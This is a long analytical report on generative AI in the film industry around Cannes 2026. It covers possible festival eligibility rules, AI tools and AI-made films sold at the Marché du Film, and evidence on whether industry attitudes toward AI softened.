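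Frémaux's comparison with organic wine shows how much work a label takes. European Union law defines the term, and inspectors check the growers. Until 2012, the EU's rules covered only the grapes. A producer could write "wine made from organic grapes" on the bottle but couldn't call the wine organic, because governments hadn't agreed on which winemaking methods to allow. The current rules let organic winemakers add sulphites, but in smaller amounts than other winemakers may use. An AI-free label would need similar decisions about what to allow in editing, and Frémaux hasn't proposed who should make them.

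Audiences would also learn less from a voluntary label than from mandatory disclosure. The label would identify some films that had avoided AI, but a film without it might be full of generated images, or its producer might not have applied.

### Have the rules changed for 2027?

Souvestre (2026) reported in *Festival de Cannes 2027* that the festival opened submissions on 17 November for its 80th edition, which will run from 11 to 22 May 2027. Producers have until 15 March to enter a feature. The festival's announcement, *Submission for films for the 2027 Official Selection is now open!*, gives the dates and doesn't mention AI.

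The Festival de Cannes' *Regulations 2027 La Cinef* (2026), which covers the section for film schools, excludes documentaries but has no clause on AI. Film students are curious and have little money, so this section would have been a natural place to start if the festival wanted to restrict AI. *Submissions are now open!* lists five entry requirements for the 2027 Directors' Fortnight, an independent programme that runs alongside the festival, and none is about AI.

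Features have separate regulations, so the rules for students don't settle what will apply to the Palme d'Or in 2027. The announcement inviting submissions doesn't mention a new ban, which would be a strange thing to leave out. But it tells applicants to read the regulations for their category before they fill in the form, and a new clause would appear in those regulations.

### What the Oscars and other festivals decided

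The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences published its rules for the 2027 Oscars on 1 May. According to Africanews' *The Oscars are drawing a new line on artificial intelligence* (2026), the rules stress human authorship but don't ban AI. Only performances "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" can compete for the acting awards. For everything else, AI tools "neither help nor harm the chance of a nomination", wording the Academy introduced in 2025.

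The word "demonstrably" means that if a voter suspects software produced an actor's tears, the film-makers have to show that it didn't. The Academy avoided deciding how much AI is too much for a film as a whole. Its firmest condition applies to particular prizes, and a film that fails it can still compete for the others.

Cannes will have some influence on how the Oscars treat AI films, because the Academy has opened its international film award to winners of the top prizes at certain festivals, including Cannes. If a film with generated images won the Palme d'Or, the Academy would have to consider it under its own rules on authorship.

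The World AI Film Festival (WAiFF), held in Cannes in April, has the opposite entry requirement. On its submissions page, WAiFF asks for "a significant use of artificial intelligence tools" and tells people whose films don't use AI not to submit them. It has to define AI use as carefully as a festival that bans it. Soderbergh's documentary, for example, might use too much AI for a strict festival but not enough to qualify for WAiFF.

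Alberto Barbera, the artistic director of the Venice festival, was more welcoming. On 1 September he called AI an "extraordinary" tool and argued that film-makers should work out how to make it serve creators without overwhelming them, according to Satellifacts' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Like Knobloch's speech, his remarks expressed an attitude and did not set an entry rule. In keeping with his view, Venice that month showed Alex Gibney's *Musk*, which uses an artificial voice.

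Manchester's animation festival went furthest in the other direction and was moving to ban entries made with generative AI, Gaur (2026) reported on 20 November in *Annecy, Ottawa, Manchester Programmers Weigh In On GenAI*. A ban makes more sense for animation than for most live-action films, because artists make every image in an animated film and that work is much of what the festival exists to celebrate. Le Film français' *Annecy 2026* (2026) reported that the Annecy animation festival, facing a protest in June, held a think tank that was supposed to lead to a white paper.

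### Five films under three rules

Suppose Cannes did want a rule for features. It could adopt a strict ban, which would exclude any film containing material from generative AI. It could adopt an authorship rule close to the Academy's, under which people must have written and directed the film and performed any roles in it, whatever tools they used. Or it could admit everything and give an AI-free label to films made without generative AI. These rules would treat five imaginary films as follows:

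| How the film uses AI | Strict ban | Authorship rule | AI-free label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans up noisy dialogue | Admitted, unless the software invents missing sound | Admitted | Yes, if the label allows minor uses |
| Matches actors' lips to a dub | Excluded, if the ban covers dubbed versions | Admitted, if the actors consent | No, if it covers dubbed versions |
| Generates 10% of the images | Excluded | Admitted | No |
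| Drafts the script | Excluded, if anyone finds out | Depends on how much a person rewrote | No, if the label covers writing |
| Generates every image and voice | Excluded | Excluded, because nobody performed the roles | No |

#### Sound clean-up

A ban on all AI would be a mistake because it would exclude films whose sound editors used software with a trained neural network to remove traffic or wind from a recording. Sound editors do this routinely, and most people who object to image generators don't object to it.

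Limiting the ban to generative AI helps, but some noise-removal programs also rebuild syllables that noise had covered, by generating sound the actor never recorded. A festival could allow repairs to what an actor said and forbid new words, a rule that sound editors could follow.

Cannes has already given prizes to a film that used AI. *Emilia Pérez*, Jacques Audiard's musical about a Mexican drug lord who transitions, was in the Competition in 2024. One of its sound mixers, Cyril Holtz, explained that the production had used voice-cloning software to extend the singing range of its star, Karla Sofía Gascón, by blending her voice with that of Camille, who co-wrote the songs. The film won the Jury Prize, and Gascón shared the award for Best Actress with three other members of the cast. A strict ban would have excluded the whole film because AI was used on some high notes. The film would have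 been eligible under an authorship rule, but the jury might have wanted to know about the voice cloning before it voted on the acting.

#### Lip-matched dubbing

A rule on dubbing has to specify which version of the film it covers. Under Article 7 of the regulations, Cannes shows films in their original language with subtitles. A Swedish film could therefore screen there without any AI and later reach American cinemas with lip movements generated by software. A ban that applied only to the version shown at Cannes would allow this, but if it also covered later versions, the director could break the rules because of something a foreign distributor did.

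A label has the same problem, because an "AI-free" poster that was accurate in Stockholm would be false in Chicago. The simplest solution would be to label a particular version of a film, just as organic certification covers a particular wine and not everything its maker sells.

#### A film with 10% AI images

This is Soderbergh's case, and the authorship rule suits it best. He decided what the images should do and where they should go, and none of them contains a role that could win an acting prize. His critics could still call the cavemen ugly, and a jury could mark the film down for them.

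Festivals would do better to ask what AI-generated material is for than to limit how much of it a film can contain. Some might still prefer a limit like the EU's rule for organic food, which lets a processed product carry the organic logo if at least 95% of its farm ingredients by weight are organic. If the same limit applied to running time, Soderbergh's film would fail and a 97-minute film with four minutes of AI would pass, though those four minutes could include a faked confession in a documentary about a murder.

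#### An AI-drafted script

If software drafted a film's script but people acted, filmed and edited it, nothing on screen would show that AI had been used. A strict ban would cover such a film only if the ban applied to words as well as pictures, and Frémaux would have no reliable way to identify the film. Programs that claim to detect AI writing make mistakes, and a writer can usually fool them by changing enough of the text.

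For writing, the authorship rule is the strictest of the three in spirit, because it is meant to reserve this kind of work for people. It is also at its vaguest here. A writer might replace every line of dialogue in an AI-generated draft but keep its plot, or keep most of the lines and invent a new ending, and could reasonably claim to be an author in either case.

Cannes could reduce the problem by attaching the condition to a prize, as the Academy does. Its jury must award Best Screenplay, and the festival could reasonably reserve that prize for scripts that people drafted. A film with an AI-drafted script could still compete for the Palme d'Or, which honours the whole work.

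#### A fully generated feature

All three rules deal easily with a film that software generated from beginning to end, but it is harder to say what counts as "fully" generated. If the director wrote the script herself and hired actors for the voices, the film begins to look like an animated feature drawn in an unusual way. Because people wrote, directed and performed it, the authorship rule as worded above would admit it, even if the rule was meant to keep such films out.

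A festival that wants to exclude AI films should be open about its reason. If it objects to software doing animators' work, it needs a rule about images, as Manchester seems to want. Authorship is the wrong ground for excluding them, because a person may well be the author of a film whose images she didn't make.

### Who would have to prove it

Only the films that Frémaux plans to invite need checking. Checking all 2,541 features submitted for 2026, at two hours each, would take one full-time employee about three years.

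The festival could handle AI roughly as it already handles copyright. Every producer who enters a film guarantees the rights to it, and if a dispute arises over a selected film, the festival can demand documents immediately. For AI, it could ask for a signed declaration on the entry form and then ask the producers of selected films for their records. The cue sheets that the Archival Producers Alliance recommends for documentaries, along with drafts of the screenplay, would be enough.

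The declaration would have to cover the finished film, because Cannes lets producers submit a working copy and directors often include rough effects they mean to replace. Frémaux told Keslassy that, with digital technology, directors work "right up until the last minute". A film could contain AI-generated placeholders in March and none in May. Generated shots could also be added after submission, if the money for effects ran out in April.

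Some producers would lie about using AI, especially if admitting it would exclude their film from Cannes. A ban would give them more reason to lie than an authorship rule, which would allow most uses. Cannes would therefore probably learn more about AI use from an authorship rule with compulsory disclosure than from a ban. It would have to punish false declarations, though, by withdrawing the film or taking back the prize, and the 2026 regulations contain no procedure for taking back a Palme d'Or.

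Festival entry rules would do little for the voice actors Frémaux promised to support. Most dubbing happens after a festival, when distributors prepare a film for other countries, and most of the films these actors dub were never at Cannes. His call for legislation was more useful to them than a ban on AI in the Competition would have been.

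## What AI companies were selling at the Cannes market

At the Cannes market in May 2026, some companies were selling AI tools and some producers were selling films made with such tools. They advertised large savings, and several insisted that their AI, unlike other kinds, was harmless.

### The market and its AI summit

Guillaume Esmiol, who runs the market, used to work on digital innovation for French television. He told Roxborough (2026), in *Cannes Market Goes Beyond Film Sales With AI, Creator Economy Focus*, that the Marché du Film is three markets, one for selling films, one for financing new ones and one for sharing knowledge. The third had about 250 panels and other events in 2026. Some 16,000 people had registered.

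"We don't want to speak about AI replacing creativity," Esmiol said. He preferred to talk about AI "enhancing creativity and creating new business opportunities", which was why he called the market's main AI event the AI for Talent Summit. Marché du Film's *Cannes Next’s AI for Talent Summit Returns for a Second Edition* lists the intended guests as top executives, investors, senior technologists and leading journalists, though the summit's name suggests actors and writers. It promises them networking for "investment opportunities in AI".

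The summit took place on a beach over two mornings, from ten until one. Marché du Film (2026) listed the themes as the use of AI in production, responsible use, and education. The programme paired the director Darren Aronofsky with James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. Other speakers came from OpenAI and Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI runs on.

Esmiol promised debates about AI's impact and invited start-ups that try to protect authors' rights. He also admitted that people define "responsible AI" differently. But the summit was for executives and investors, so a dubbing artist worried about her job was unlikely to get in.

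Some companies held their own events. NewHollywood.com, which sells AI tools to studios, gathered about 100 people on a yacht. 影视风向标, the Chinese article whose account of del Toro's speech is doubtful, reports that ByteDance's cloud business held a summit for more than 100 partners to promote its video generator, Seedance 2.0. The director Jia Zhangke reportedly attended.

### Flawless and NewHollywood.com

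Flawless sells DeepEditor, software that changes what an actor appears to say. According to the company's product page, an editor uploads a shot with a new recording of the dialogue, and the software produces a draft in which the actor's lips match the new words. The editor corrects the draft frame by frame. The production then asks for the actor's approval through a system called the Artistic Rights Treasury before paying for a final version. DeepEditor can also move an actor's performance from one take onto the picture from another.

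The company also uses this method for dubbing, as it did on *Watch the Skies*. Someone still has to supply the new voice, so lip-matching doesn't by itself replace a dubbing artist. It mainly avoids reshoots, which would require a producer to bring back the actors and hire a crew to film, light and dress them.

One customer, the comedy *Playdate*, replaced five lines of swearing and got a PG-13 rating instead of an R, which let younger viewers watch it without an adult. Its producer says on the product page that the change "directly drove the viewership". Flawless co-founder Scott Mann had earlier done the same with his thriller *Fall*. The technology site TNW (2025) reported that *Fall* cost $3 million and took in $21 million. Both films did well, but nobody knows how they would have done with the swearing left in.

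Consent helped Flawless get its product accepted. Mann told TNW (2025) that the studio Lionsgate was ready to pull *Fall* from release unless the actors' union was satisfied. He said his team had planned for consent early on. The union later endorsed the approach.

Alan Pao's NewHollywood.com works on less visible jobs. TheWrap reported that studios including Disney were using its tools for storyboards, accounting and scheduling. Artists are paid to draw storyboards, which plan a film shot by shot, while production accountants handle the money and assistant directors handle the schedule. Pao gave no figures for how much of these workers' time the software saves. There is no public sign yet that the screenplay he was testing his writing tool on has reached production.

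### Darren Aronofsky's history shorts

When Aronofsky came to Cannes, his studio, Primordial Soup, was still releasing *On This Day… 1776*, its series of AI-generated shorts about the American Revolution. History suits video generators because a conventional production would have to pay for period costumes, wagons, muskets and sets. The costume makers, set builders and extras who normally work on such productions have the most to lose from this use of AI.

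Aronofsky said at the summit that he would always be able to tell stories, which may be true for him. But he had top billing at an event about enhancing creativity after releasing films in which software did the work of a camera crew and an art department. Google also had a business reason to share a stage with him, because its DeepMind laboratory has partnered with Primordial Soup since 2025. Aronofsky doesn't seem to have said anything at Cannes about what the shorts cost.

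### Jon Erwin's *Moses*

Jon Erwin told TheWrap that *The Old Stories: Moses*, starring Ben Kingsley, took half the usual time and budget. The Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs* describes how he made it. Erwin shot all three episodes in a week on a Los Angeles soundstage, with a crew of 100. The crew stacked cardboard boxes as columns for Pharaoh's palace, and AI covered them with carvings. The set had room for 20 extras, and AI added hundreds more.

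For the parting of the Red Sea, Erwin's team typed prompts to generate 18 versions of the water in under an hour, which would have taken effects artists weeks. They projected the wave on a wall of screens so that Kingsley could react to it. Erwin also used AI to make Kingsley look younger, but he said the performance was off limits and that replacing an actor was his "line in the sand."

The claim about speed is believable. Erwin had the idea at Christmas, wrote the script in January and had Amazon's approval by the end of that month. American viewers could watch the series in mid-May. But Foust, a reviewer for Crosswalk, put the episodes at about 20 minutes each. At that length, the first episode, which took three months instead of six, is less than half as long as a typical hour of drama.

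The cost claim is harder to assess because Erwin won't disclose the budget. He told the Herald that this kind of work could go three to five times faster and cost "less than 30%" of the usual amount, a much bigger saving than he described to TheWrap.

The best figures come from an earlier series, *House of David*. Jeff Thomas, who directed two episodes of its second season, said each episode of that season cost less than $5 million, while studios thought a show on that scale needed $12 million to $15 million. That would be a saving of roughly 60% or more, but only relative to the studios' estimate. The first season would be a fairer baseline, since it had 70 AI-generated shots and the second had 400, but Erwin hasn't published the first season's budget either.

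When the reporter asked about the extras whom AI had displaced, Erwin rejected the comparison, saying that without AI *Moses* "would have never been made". If so, the extras lost no work on this series, but nobody saved half a budget either, because the savings Erwin describes depend on a comparison with a conventional version that, by his own account, would not have existed.

Some people probably lost work on *House of David*. The production filmed only in Greece at first, then moved part of its second season to Los Angeles, which helped crews there at the expense of crews in Greece. AI can also take over a lot of rotoscoping, the slow tracing of actors' outlines so that artists can change the background. Effects companies in India and elsewhere do much of this work for the industry.

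Erwin argues that cheaper shows will mean more shows, and so more jobs overall. But if each show needs half as much labour, studios have to make twice as many to employ the same number of people, and if it needs 30% as much, more than three times as many. Viewers don't have three times as much time to watch, although lower costs could bring some productions back to Los Angeles.

Erwin also offers his production method as a paid service to other studios through Innovative Dreams, which he launched a month before Cannes. Luma (2026), his AI partner in the venture, announced that Amazon Web Services was backing it.

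Critics disagreed about the result. Plugged In's *The Old Stories* said *Moses* stood out for its casting and technology. Joseph Holmes, in Religion Unplugged's *‘The Old Stories*, often couldn't tell whether he was watching a person until the moment had passed, so he thought the AI had damaged the one thing Erwin wanted to protect, the actors' performances. By July, Amazon had renewed Erwin's biblical show *House of David* for a third season, according to Family Theater's *Wonder Project's ‘The Old Stories* (2026).

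### *Bitcoin* and the missing $230 million

Doug Liman's thriller *Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi* was the most expensive AI project on sale. Its producers said it cost $70 million and would have cost more than $300 million without AI. According to TheWrap's *Inside Doug Liman’s $70 Million AI-Made Movie*, Liman shot it in 20 days in a former car showroom in London, with grey screens on every side and plain overhead light. AI software from Acme AI & FX, a company the producers founded while developing the film, would add the settings and lighting afterwards.

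The publicity called the film the first "fully-generated" AI feature of studio quality, but the producers' own account contradicts this. Casey Affleck, Gal Gadot and the rest of the cast performed in real costumes, and the producers say AI won't alter their performances. The production designer, Oliver Scholl, made drawings and 3D models by hand and on a computer, which were then given to the AI.

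The $300 million figure comes from the producer Ryan Kavanaugh, who said his team had budgeted a conventional shoot in about 200 locations, from Antarctica to Las Vegas. He called that version "obviously unproducible", so, as with *Moses*, the saving is measured against a film nobody would have made. No Film School's *Doug Liman Just Shot a $70M AI Thriller in a Gray Box* doubted that a thriller about a journalist could cost so much, and suggested the film might be a demonstration to sell Acme's services. The A.V. Club's *Reports from Doug Liman's Big Gray AI Movie Box sound bleak* pointed out that most film-makers would have dismissed a script with that many locations as impractical. Cutting the number to 40 would have saved a great deal of money without AI.

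A better baseline is Kerry Conran's *Sky Captain and the World of Tomorrow* (2004), which was made in London before generative AI existed, with actors in front of screens and computer-generated settings throughout. It also cost about $70 million, or roughly $120 million in 2026 prices. By that comparison, Liman's method saved around 40%, not 77%. The *Sky Captain* budget was actually spent, but it is only one film, and its settings were stylised, whereas Liman wants his to look real.

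No line-by-line budget for *Bitcoin* is public. The producers did give TheWrap staff numbers, which show how the work moved:

| Group | Number | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cast | 107 | Up to 20 days of shooting |
| Shooting crew | 100 | 20 days of shooting |
| Other crew | 54 | Not stated |
| AI artists | 55 | 30 weeks of post-production |

If every AI artist worked a five-day week throughout, they would put in 8,250 working days, compared with 2,000 for the shooting crew. At an assumed rate of $600 a day, the AI artists would cost about $5 million, or 7% of the budget. The stars were probably expensive, and some of the money may also have gone into developing software that Acme can reuse on the ten other films it says it is planning.

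Garrett Grant, one of Acme's founders, said the company had made sure that "every crew member is sustained and accounted for". That can't include the lighting crew the film would normally have hired. The cinematographer, Henry Braham, kept his job, but he lit the scenes with AI, so the film didn't need people to carry and set up his lamps. It also needed less travel and set-building.

The sales company 193 sold the film at the market to Sun Distribution for Latin America, Spain and South Africa, Screen Daily reported. If Liman kept to his schedule, he finished post-production by about mid-November. In early December, there was still no sign of an American distributor or a release date.

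### *Hell Grind* was in Cannes, but not at the festival

Software generated the pictures for *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute fantasy about four thieves who open a portal to the underworld. The Cannes Film Festival didn't select it, though several headlines in May announced that a wholly AI-generated film had premiered there. Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* corrected the claim, which the *Wall Street Journal* had also suggested, and compared it to a band hiring a pub's back room in Glastonbury and claiming to have played the music festival.

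Higgsfield, the San Francisco company whose platform the film-makers used, showed the trailer for *Hell Grind* at an industry event on 16 May. Screen Daily reported that the film would premiere on 21 May at the Olympia, a cinema in Cannes. JoBlo's *The explosive trailer for Hell Grind presents the first sci-fi heist film* described the premiere as a screening "to the market", although the market had closed the day before.

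Higgsfield says that 15 people, most of them in Almaty, Kazakhstan, made the film in two weeks for under $500,000. It puts the cost of a comparable conventional film at about $50 million. The two weeks cover only what the company calls the execution phase, which came after the film-makers had worked on the idea and script for several years.

The team spent about $400,000 of the budget on computing. For the first 25 minutes, it generated 16,181 clips and used 253 shots, or one for every 64 clips. The clips ran about 15 seconds each, or about 67 hours in total. At the same rate, the whole film would have taken about 61,500 clips, at a computing cost of about $6.50 each. Alex Mashrabov, who runs Higgsfield, admitted that making complex scenes felt like using a "slot machine".

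Computing may soon be the easiest of these costs to cut. Sand.ai's MAGI-2, released in November, costs half a yuan (about seven US cents) per second. At that price, the same number of clips would cost about $65,000, and fewer failed attempts would reduce the total further.

Higgsfield's figures leave less than $100,000 for everything else. Even if none of that went on music or sound, an equal split among 15 people would give each less than $6,700. The film was cheap partly because it had no on-screen actors, camera crew or sets, and perhaps also because its makers accepted low pay for a chance to direct a feature.

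The $50 million comparison works only if audiences value *Hell Grind* as much as a film that cost $50 million. A low-budget action film with Kazakh actors is closer to what this team could otherwise have made. If everyone can produce spectacle cheaply, buyers will stop paying much for it. Kent Sanderson, head of the American distributor Bleecker Street, told a Cannes panel that within a couple of years people would probably be able to make something in their basement that looks like a Marvel film, Newsday reported.

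Chuck Russell, the director of *The Mask*, praised the film at Cannes and called its characters "charming". Russell had no creative part in it, but his AI company has a partnership with Higgsfield. Bolies, in *'Hell Grind' AI-Generated Film Premieres at Cannes*, later described watching it in a cinema as surreal and something he "endured". He took the A train downtown to see it, so the film evidently reached New York, though there is no sign of a wide release.

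Mikhail Kumarov, one of the film's several directors, said the future is "one person making a whole film". Erwin and Liman's producers told the industry that AI would keep people employed, whereas Kumarov saw the absence of other people as an advantage.

### Is assistive AI the safe kind?

Scott Mann wore a "Fuck AI" pin at Cannes while promoting his own AI tools. He told TheWrap that assistive AI is safe and that everyone uses it, but that the technology's "dark side" would destroy the industry. The pin was aimed at software that copies people's work and faces without permission, so he was less inconsistent than he looked. But his defence relies on a clear distinction between assistive and generative AI, and his own product is both.

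Flawless' *Ethical Data and Artistic Rights* defines generative AI as creating new content from scratch, including faces, voices and performances, and assistive AI as refining real footage. Some edits fit both definitions. For example, if an actor says "I'll leave tomorrow" on camera and the producer later needs "I'll leave tonight", the actor can record the new line and the software will change his lip movements to match. This refines real footage, because his eyes, body and surroundings stay as they were, but it also generates images of his mouth saying something he never said on camera.

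Flawless used to describe its software as generative AI. *Cinematic Lip Syncing*, the company's home page in September 2024, advertised "generative AI tools" and offered to create new lines and performances "using GenAI". The Broadcast Bridge's *Flawless Launches DeepEditor Beta, The AI Tool Transforming Filmmaking* still referred to "AI-generated content". On its 2026 product page, Flawless says that DeepEditor does not generate performances. The software has probably improved since 2024, but it has the same name and does the same job.

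The newer label helps companies sell their tools. Flawless tells customers that its method keeps the results eligible for copyright, while the eligibility of purely AI-generated material is doubtful. Studios also want to avoid trouble with the unions. TheWrap reported that Netflix paid $600 million for InterPositive, Ben Affleck's company, whose AI tools assist with post-production and are trained on footage the company shot and on each film's own material.

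The other products at Cannes don't divide neatly either:

| Use of AI | Does it start from people's work? | Does it generate pictures? | Who may lose work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling a shoot | Yes, the script | No | Production office staff |
| Drawing storyboards | Yes, the script | Yes | Storyboard artists |
| Changing a line and the lips | Yes, filmed footage | Yes | Reshoot crews |
| Adding crowds to *Moses* | Yes, filmed footage | Yes | Extras and effects artists |
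| Lighting and settings in *Bitcoin* | Yes, filmed footage and designs | Yes | Lighting crews and set builders |
| Making *Hell Grind* | Yes, the script | Yes, all of them | Actors and nearly everyone on a set |

Scheduling is the only one of these uses that generates no pictures, and even it could put someone out of work. "Safe" can mean that a tool doesn't copy an actor without consent, or that it doesn't reduce anyone's work. Flawless has a good case for the first meaning but a weak one for the second, because it sells a way to avoid reshoots.

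In 2024, when Flawless called its tools generative, it also said it had trained them entirely on legitimately sourced data and protected artists' rights, so its case on consent and copying never depended on the word "assistive". If those claims were true, generative AI can be responsible. An assistive tool would still be harmful if a company trained it on stolen films or used it to put words in an actor's mouth against his will.

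The label matters much less than the contract to the actor whose line was changed from "tomorrow" to "tonight". The new SAG-AFTRA terms require his new consent for a line that wasn't in his script when he finished the scene, but not for a scripted line moved from one take to another. Flawless' system lets him review and reject both kinds of change, so it can protect him more than the union terms do if the production agrees to respect his decision. The crew who would have worked on the reshoot have no say over either kind of change.

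## Did the film industry's attitude to AI soften?

On 19 May, a week into the festival, the Associated Press wrote that "in many quarters, the tone is softening". TheWrap's headline made a bolder claim, that curiosity was winning over fear, but its article limited this to "some film professionals". Both articles describe a change, but the only figures either gives from earlier years are for attendance at one conference.

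### Whom the reporters quoted

The Associated Press report, which Newsday carried, quotes seven people: Scott Mann, Soderbergh, Moore, Jackson, James Gray, the distributor Kent Sanderson and Frémaux. TheWrap quotes or paraphrases nine, and Mann, Moore and Jackson are in both articles.

Mann, whose company Flawless sells AI editing tools, is the most prominent of those who say attitudes have softened. The first and last quotations in the Associated Press article are his, and the first includes the phrase "definitely a turning point". TheWrap's article opens with his pin and ends with his view that the industry has accepted AI. He may be right, but he had a product to promote that week, and the Associated Press spoke to him outside his company's party.

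Four more of the nine people TheWrap cited had a stake in AI. Alan Pao sells AI tools, Jon Erwin sells a production method, Darren Aronofsky's studio makes AI shorts, and Todd Terrazas co-founded the AI on the Lot conference. Del Toro and Seth Rogen opposed AI. Only Moore and Jackson neither had a stake in it nor opposed it.

The Associated Press drew on a wider range of people. Only Mann was selling AI, and Gray and Sanderson were fairly relaxed about it but had no obvious stake in it. But Sanderson's remark that AI "is going to be a part of our business" was more a forecast than a welcome, and Frémaux was calling for legislation.

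These four receptive people had nothing obvious to sell, but neither outlet showed that any of them had changed their mind. Jackson wasn't new to AI, since his team had used machine learning to separate voices from instruments on old Beatles recordings for his 2021 series *Get Back*. Both articles also left out Moore's doubt about whether the industry was protecting itself, which China Daily (2026) had reported on 13 May. Del Toro's views are the easiest to follow over several years, and he became more hostile to AI.

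Terrazas, an organiser of AI on the Lot, said the conference had grown from 600 people to 1,200, and he expected 2,000 in June. This growth does not necessarily mean that attitudes to AI softened, because people go to such a conference out of curiosity, to find work, or because they are afraid of losing it.

### Four meanings of "attitude"

Cannes offered much more evidence of what people in film say about AI than of whether they use it, pay for it or vote to allow it. A production designer might complain about AI over dinner, use it at work for rough sketches, refuse to pay for it herself and vote for a contract that allows it on conditions. Any of these could be called her attitude to AI.

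| Meaning | Evidence from Cannes | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What people say in public | Speeches, interviews and panels | Mostly famous directors and people selling AI |
| What they use in private | Mann's claim that everyone uses assistive AI, and what people told Stephen Follows at the market | No count of users |
| What they buy | Regional sales of *Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi*, but no buyer for Soderbergh's film | Two films, which buyers may have judged on other grounds |
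| What rules they would accept | Frémaux's call for legislation | One festival director, with no details |

If people are becoming less reluctant to admit using AI, public comments about it will sound warmer even if they use it no more than before. According to TheWrap, Erwin was surprised that other producers weren't already working as he does. He and Mann had different tools in mind, so both could be right, but "everyone is using it" is weak evidence that many filmmakers use AI to generate crowds and palaces.

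People can also use a tool without approving of it. A storyboard artist may use an image generator because her producer now gives her two days instead of five.

Spending is better evidence of the industry's attitude than what people say. Follows cites a *Hollywood Reporter* article about agents, producers and studios from Los Angeles who were flying to Stockholm to meet Zack London, the maker of the Gossip Goblin films. The trips suggest serious interest, though a meeting is not a purchase. London also didn't need to come to Cannes to attract them, so the festival may be a poor place to look for this kind of interest.

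The best evidence on attitudes to AI rules came from Hollywood, where actors approved their new contract. Turnout was so low that only about 18% of eligible voters voted yes. The contract also covered pay, so an actor could vote for it and still want much stricter limits on AI.

### Counting the market's conference sessions

Before the festival, Follows (2026), in *What does the Marché du Film 2026 programme say*, counted the events that mentioned AI in three years of the market's conference schedules, which covered 742 events and 1,664 speakers. We can also use his totals to calculate the share of events that mentioned AI, if 2025 had the 239 events left after subtracting the other two years from the three-year total.

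| Year | All events | Events mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 260 | 27 | 10.4% |
| 2025 | 239 | 21 | 8.8% |
| 2026 | 243 | 31 | 12.8% |

The number of AI events was 48% higher in 2026 than in 2025, but only 15% higher than in 2024. Follows thinks the number dipped in 2025 because of fatigue after the first excitement about ChatGPT. TheWrap found people "noticeably more receptive" than a year earlier, when the number of events was at its low point.

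The session titles changed more than the number of sessions did. In 2024 a typical panel discussed what AI meant for film-makers. By 2026 one session explained how AI agents give sales teams an unfair advantage, and another covered voices, rights and creative control. The organisers' focus had moved from whether AI mattered to how companies could use it.

Follows also found a shift from panels to workshops, but only in virtual production, which usually means filming actors in front of screens that show computer-generated settings. The sessions on it began in 2025 as a series of panels, but 13 of the 17 in 2026 were workshops. One topic was how to add an AI tool to such a shoot, but virtual production long predates generative AI. Across the whole market, the number of panels grew from 95 in 2024 to 116, so the figures aren't evidence that the industry had moved from discussing AI to using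 it.

He suspects panels multiplied partly because each one has room for four sponsors, and companies will pay to put their chief executives on stage. If so, the number of AI sessions partly reflects AI companies' marketing budgets. The market also set the tone, since its head, Guillaume Esmiol, had told Roxborough he didn't want talk of AI replacing creativity.

The schedules were incomplete too. Follows found no speaker from OpenAI, although Roxborough's preview had listed one for the AI for Talent Summit. The programme Follows used probably didn't include the speakers at that invitation-only event.

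The most persuasive evidence of softening is Follows's impression after a week at the market. He wrote that in 2025 AI seemed to be everywhere but nobody knew what to do with it, whereas in 2026 people spoke openly about using it for analysis and storyboards. He is only one observer, but he compared the same market in both years and distinguished between uses of AI.

### Martin Scorsese's storyboards

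The use of AI for storyboards was less settled than it had seemed at the market. A few days after the festival, Black Forest Labs, the German company that makes the image generator FLUX, announced Martin Scorsese as an adviser and published a short film of him storyboarding with its software. He said he had been drawing his own storyboards for 70 years and had always struggled to show a crew what was in his head.

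By 4 June, Euronews' *R-AI-ging Bull* (2026) was reporting a backlash. The director Boots Riley suggested that the company must have given Scorsese a lot of money, according to Movieplayer.it's *Martin Scorsese sostiene l'IA nel cinema e finisce nel mirino*. The Art Directors Guild followed with a statement, printed in TheWrap's *Martin Scorsese Slammed by Art Directors Guild for AI Support* (2026), that accused him of turning his back on the artists who had helped make his films and called his support for AI "a betrayal of the collaborative nature of cinema". The guild also said such software was probably trained on its members' work without consent or payment.

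If Scorsese draws his own storyboards, the software may be replacing his own drawing rather than a guild member's job. But he said in the promotional film that the idea would be to make a film "in your private room" and then pass it on to a crew of 50 or 100. An art director who receives a finished-looking picture from him instead of a rough sketch has less of the set left to invent, even if she keeps her job.

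Scorsese isn't much of a convert, because he had been trying new technology for years. He defended himself by pointing to the 3D in *Hugo* and the software that de-aged his actors in *The Irishman*. His link to the company was also partly commercial. TheWrap, citing *The New York Times*, reported that an investment firm co-founded by his manager, Rick Yorn, had introduced him to the company. It was unclear whether he had used AI to prepare his next film, *What Happens at Night*.

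Piwoński (2026) wrote in *Martin Scorsese pod ostrzałem po słowach o AI* at the start of July that Scorsese had tried to calm the dispute without much success. The guild has nearly 3,000 members, including storyboard artists, illustrators and set designers. Follows had been talking to buyers, sellers, financiers and festival programmers, who could discuss AI storyboards comfortably because few of them draw storyboards for a living.

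### The protest against *Danse Macabre*

On 22 June, protesters disrupted the premiere of Hisko Hulsing's short film *Danse Macabre* at the Annecy animation festival. Hulsing told Lang (2026), in *Annecy Defends Hisko Hulsing After AI Screening Protest*, that before the film started, about 100 people walked out and some of those who stayed began to boo. Many wore matching stickers against generative AI, so he thought they had planned the protest.

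Soderbergh's critics at Cannes had seen the cavemen, but anyone who booed *Danse Macabre* before the first frame was objecting to how Hulsing had made it, and a more beautiful film would not have helped. He had explained in advance that his team combined hand-painted artwork and 3D animation with AI models trained on his own oil paintings. That largely answers the complaint about copying other artists, though if he adapted an existing model, as people usually do, it had probably already been trained on other people's pictures.

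Le Film français reported that the AI tool accounted for only 5% of the process of making the film. This can't be compared with Soderbergh's 10%, which is a share of the footage, because software that gives a film its painted look could take up 5% of the work and still affect nearly every frame. But the 5% figure suggests that many of the protesters would not accept a small amount of AI as a compromise.

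Annecy had seen protests before. In 2024 some of the audience booed a French music video made with generative AI, and the festival's artistic director, Marcel Jean, told Screen Daily (2024) that it was important to have the debate. In 2025 about 150 people from animation, video game, writers' and actors' guilds demonstrated on the lawn outside the main venue, according to Animation Magazine. The two protests can't be compared by size, so they don't show that opposition grew, but there is no sign that it softened.

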